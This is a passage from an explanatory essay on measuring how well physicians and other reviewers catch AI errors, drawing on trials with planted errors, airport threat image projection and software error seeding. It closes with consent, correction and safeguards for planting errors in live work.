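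Planted errors may also make the light look better than it would be in a clinic. GPT-5.1 was one of the three raters, and it can probably recognise many errors that somebody else put into its text. The light would probably show a reassuring colour more often for natural errors, because GPT-5.1 would have made them itself and the other two models might make the same ones.

Physicians who took the accuracy reminder literally would have trusted these recommendations too much, because the model scores 90% on medical tests but was wrong in half of the cases here. One group got both the reminder and the light and the other got neither, so nobody can tell whether the reminder helped, did nothing or reduced the benefit of the light.

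### When the second signal is wrong

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians in dermatology with CORA, a system that looks up medical sources and cites them in its answers. CORA's errors occurred naturally. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could revise their own answer.

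Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 correct ones. But their response to CORA depended heavily on whether they thought at least one source supported it.

| | Source judged to support CORA's answer | No source judged to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance (CORA right, physician wrong at first) | 76.9% of 121 | 34.0% of 50 |
| Relative self-reliance (CORA wrong, physician right at first) | 34.8% of 23 | 92.0% of 25 |
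| d′ (calculated) | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Reluctance to follow, c (calculated) | −0.6 | 0.9 |

When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The calculated values suggest that apparent support mainly made them more willing to follow CORA. The lower d′ could easily be due to chance because there were so few wrong answers.

Paying attention to the sources was still sensible. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians found a supporting source, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. A signal like this improves average accuracy but also makes people more likely to accept the remaining errors.

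However, the comparison isn't randomized. A physician who found the wrong answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously, despite instructions to rate support separately from correctness. To establish the cause, testers would have to randomly attach supporting or unrelated sources to the same answers.

Agreement between AI systems can mislead people in the same way. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from two AI systems. Teams that were right at first were misled 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when both systems gave the same wrong answer. The three models behind a traffic light could have the same effect, and their average would hide how many of them agreed.

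One alternative is to give people evidence without a verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested ten forms of help for people checking sentences from Gemini, Google's AI model. They focused on sentences for which an AI checker had low confidence in its label. Showing the label and confidence led people to rely too much on the checker. Showing only search results and quotations helped when the checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

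### Highlighted errors in business summaries

An older experiment tried to distinguish better reading from following a signal. In *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2024), researchers at MIT and Accenture asked business researchers at Accenture to write two company summaries using text from ChatGPT. The participants, who numbered 140 according to Fortune (2024), had 70 hours and could consult any source.

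One group saw plain text. A second saw doubtful statements in orange and a blue list of things the text had left out. A third also saw confirmed statements in purple. Participants believed they were trying out a possible future tool, but the researchers had used both software and people to choose the highlights. They had also planted some errors without highlighting them.

People with plain text missed 31% more errors than the others in the first summary and 10% more in the second. They noticed 17% of the omissions, compared with 54% in the second group and 48% in the third, both of which got a list of missing material. The third group took 43% longer than people with plain text on the first summary and 61% longer on the second, while the second group did not take significantly longer.

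MIT Sloan Management Review gives no separate figure for the errors that the tool didn't highlight, so the improvement may come entirely from errors that it did. A separate figure could also have shown whether highlighting made people read the rest of the text more or less carefully. People in all three groups gave nearly the same answer when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for, so their answers show no sign of a lasting improvement in judgment.

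### From the test to the job

Twenty residents or 44 physicians are a small basis for conclusions about a profession. Small trials give imprecise estimates, and those that reach significance tend to exaggerate the effect. The traffic-light trial planned for 50 physicians and ended with 72, and its p-value of 0.016 is harder to interpret without knowing when the researchers decided on the larger number. Random assignment still makes a small trial a fair comparison, and even the lower end of the first trial's interval, 8 points, is a large loss. The small number of errors is harder to defend, because three planted errors can't represent all the ways ChatGPT gets a diagnosis wrong.

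Written cases leave out much of what physicians use. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* acknowledges that clinicians normally know the patient's history and choose between more than two actions. It also says that its participants probably assumed somebody had validated the AI. The task may also fall outside the participants' usual work. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, 59 of the 68 participants were nurses, who don't ordinarily make all the diagnoses the cases asked for.

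A written case gives everyone the same facts and has a known answer, whereas the right diagnosis for a real patient may take weeks to emerge. Simulated consultations are a compromise between the two. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* used an AI assistant that made natural errors. When physicians saw a wrong suggestion, their diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the AI made a wrong suggestion in the background and nobody saw it, physicians still made the matching mistake in 19 of 47 consultations (40%), and the difference was not significant.

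If 40% of physicians would make the AI's mistake anyway, the same features of the case probably lead both to it. Planting a diagnosis that few physicians would think of makes it easier to isolate the AI's influence, but that error may also be easier to catch than the ones the AI makes on its own.

People tend to check more when they know researchers are watching. The physicians' training and the follow-up trial's supervised session also encouraged care. Defenders of these tests can treat the results as a best case, since physicians who miss errors under supervision are unlikely to catch more during a busy workday.

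That argument is weaker because not every difference makes the test easier than the job. No patient suffers if a physician misdiagnoses an invented case, so she may accept a recommendation that she would discuss with a colleague if the patient were real. Low stakes matter less when testers compare two versions of a tool, because both groups have equally little to lose. But they still matter if the better version works by making careless people careful, because people may already be careful when the stakes are high.

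Time can distort a result in either direction. The physicians in Lahore had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, much longer than someone who approves drafted messages between appointments has. The residents in Ankara filled in an online form without supervision and could have looked things up. Testers can address this by randomly assigning different time limits. A single session also can't show what happens after weeks of use. Jain and colleagues found that as people got better at checking sentences, even the search results and quotations stopped helping, and labels and confidence scores made them less accurate.

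Errors were much more common in these trials than in most working systems. If 5% of recommendations were wrong, a physician would have to diagnose 60 cases, on average, to see three wrong ones. If a planted error lowers the score by 28 points in the case it affects, errors in 5% of cases would lower the average score by only 1.4 points. But the loss in each affected case could be larger than 28 points, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

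Since these differences push in opposite directions, testers can't correct for them with one adjustment. They need some measurements from the job itself.

### Known errors in live work

Airports have for years measured how well screeners detect weapons on the job. Real weapons are so rare in luggage that screeners would otherwise hardly ever learn whether they can spot one. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes the usual solution, in which a computer adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and the screener gets feedback on whether she detected it. At many airports in the European Union, a screener who misses too many of these added images must take extra training and pass a test before she returns to work.

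A company could do the same with AI outputs. If employees review a chatbot's draft replies to customers, the software could occasionally change a refund period from 30 days to 60 and record whether the reviewer notices. Reviewers would be doing their normal work at their normal speed, so most of the objections to artificial tests would no longer apply.

The planted errors must still look natural. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the altered images from their own airport. Of these images, 34% had a visible flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying openly on a small purse. The share was 65% for objects added to loose items in a tray and 8% for objects added to a bag. Screeners who learn to look for such flaws could score well without getting better at finding weapons.

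The airport's average hit rate was 88%. If screeners caught every one of the unrealistic images, they caught about 82% of the realistic ones:

(88 − 34) / (100 − 34) ≈ 82%

So the unrealistic images could make screeners look better than they are, but not hugely so. Repetition may be another weakness. Each stored threat appeared about 376 times a year on average across the airport, so experienced screeners may come to recognize some of them. An employer that plants errors in AI drafts would need to keep writing new ones for the same reason, and because old errors stop resembling those that current models make.

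To measure false alarms as well, an employer needs to check a random sample of the unaltered drafts that reviewers flagged and count how many were correct.

Planting errors changes the work as well. Airports plant weapons partly because more frequent targets and regular feedback should keep screeners alert. The hit rate among these screeners may therefore be higher than it would be in a workplace that plants nothing. A tester can disturb ordinary work less by planting only one error in every 200 outputs, but then needs 4,000 outputs to get 20 planted errors.

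### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Software testers plant errors for another purpose, in a technique called error seeding. They put known bugs into a program, let other testers search it, and use the share of planted bugs found to estimate how many natural bugs remain.

Suppose an editor reviews a large batch of AI-written product descriptions that contains 20 planted errors. She finds 12 of them, along with 9 natural errors that a second person confirms. If both kinds of error are equally easy to find, she also found about 60% of the natural ones:

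catch rate = 12 / 20 = 60%

natural errors in all = 9 / 0.6 = 15

About six natural errors therefore remain in the batch. If the batch contains 300 descriptions with at most one natural error each, the AI's error rate is about 5%. Testers need this figure to judge whether people trust a product the right amount.

With only 20 planted errors, the estimate is rough. The exact 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 36% to 81%, which puts the total number of natural errors between 11 and 25. The true uncertainty is wider, because chance also affected how many natural errors the editor found.

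The assumption of equal difficulty matters even more.

| Editor's true catch rate for natural errors | Natural errors in all | Still in the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11 | 2 |
| 60% | 15 | 6 |
| 30% | 30 | 21 |

Experiments have found planted errors sometimes harder and sometimes easier to catch than natural ones, depending on how testers made them. Testers can make the difficulty more similar by planting natural errors that reviewers found in earlier batches. These will still be a little too easy to catch, because a reviewer has already caught each one.

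Some natural errors may also be almost impossible for this editor to find. If she wrongly believes that a certain fabric is waterproof, she will pass every description that repeats the claim. Testing her with planted errors will detect this only if one of them involves the same belief. Otherwise, the estimate of 15 would be too low, and a second editor who doesn't share the belief would be more useful than more planted errors.

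### Consent, correction and removal

A test with false outputs requires some concealment, but people can consent to it without knowing which outputs are false. Before a trial, testers can explain that the AI may make mistakes and that they will reveal some details only afterwards. An ethics committee should know the full design. The first Lahore trial had a committee's approval, and its AEA RCT Registry entry stated in a field marked as hidden that three of six recommendations were flawed. But the entry's public summary mentioned deliberate errors, so a participant who looked it up could have learned about them.

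In live work, an employer can tell staff that the software sometimes plants errors, without saying when. Employees may find it hard to refuse to take part, so they should also know beforehand who will see their scores and what a low score will lead to. Extra training is easier to justify than a penalty, especially when a score depends on only a few errors. Customers and patients haven't agreed to the test, so planted errors must not affect them.

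An added gun is only a picture, so there is no extra weapon to get on the plane. A false dose in a reply to a patient is dangerous as soon as somebody sends it. The software therefore has to control the whole path of an altered output. For a drafted reply, it could work like this:

1. The software saves the original draft and shows the altered copy only to the reviewer. It leaves urgent messages alone.

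2. Whatever the reviewer does, whether she flags, edits or approves the draft, nothing goes out yet. The software shows her the planted error at once.

3. It deletes the altered copy, including anything the reviewer has copied from it into the patient's record, and restores the original.

4. She reviews the original from the beginning, because the planted error may have distracted her from a natural one.

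5. If she leaves the draft open for more than a few minutes, or a colleague opens it, the software restores the original automatically.

If an employer can't guarantee the third step, for instance because reviewers pass on information by telephone, it should run the test on a copy of the work after the real decision has been made. This makes the test less realistic, but a missed error can't reach anyone.

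Debriefing after a trial should cover each false output separately. A physician who has read a convincing but wrong argument for a diagnosis may remember the argument and forget where it came from. She needs to see the false claim corrected, with evidence, before she next treats a patient. Testers should also say which errors they planted. Otherwise she may conclude that ChatGPT misdiagnoses half of all cases and reject advice that would help her patients.
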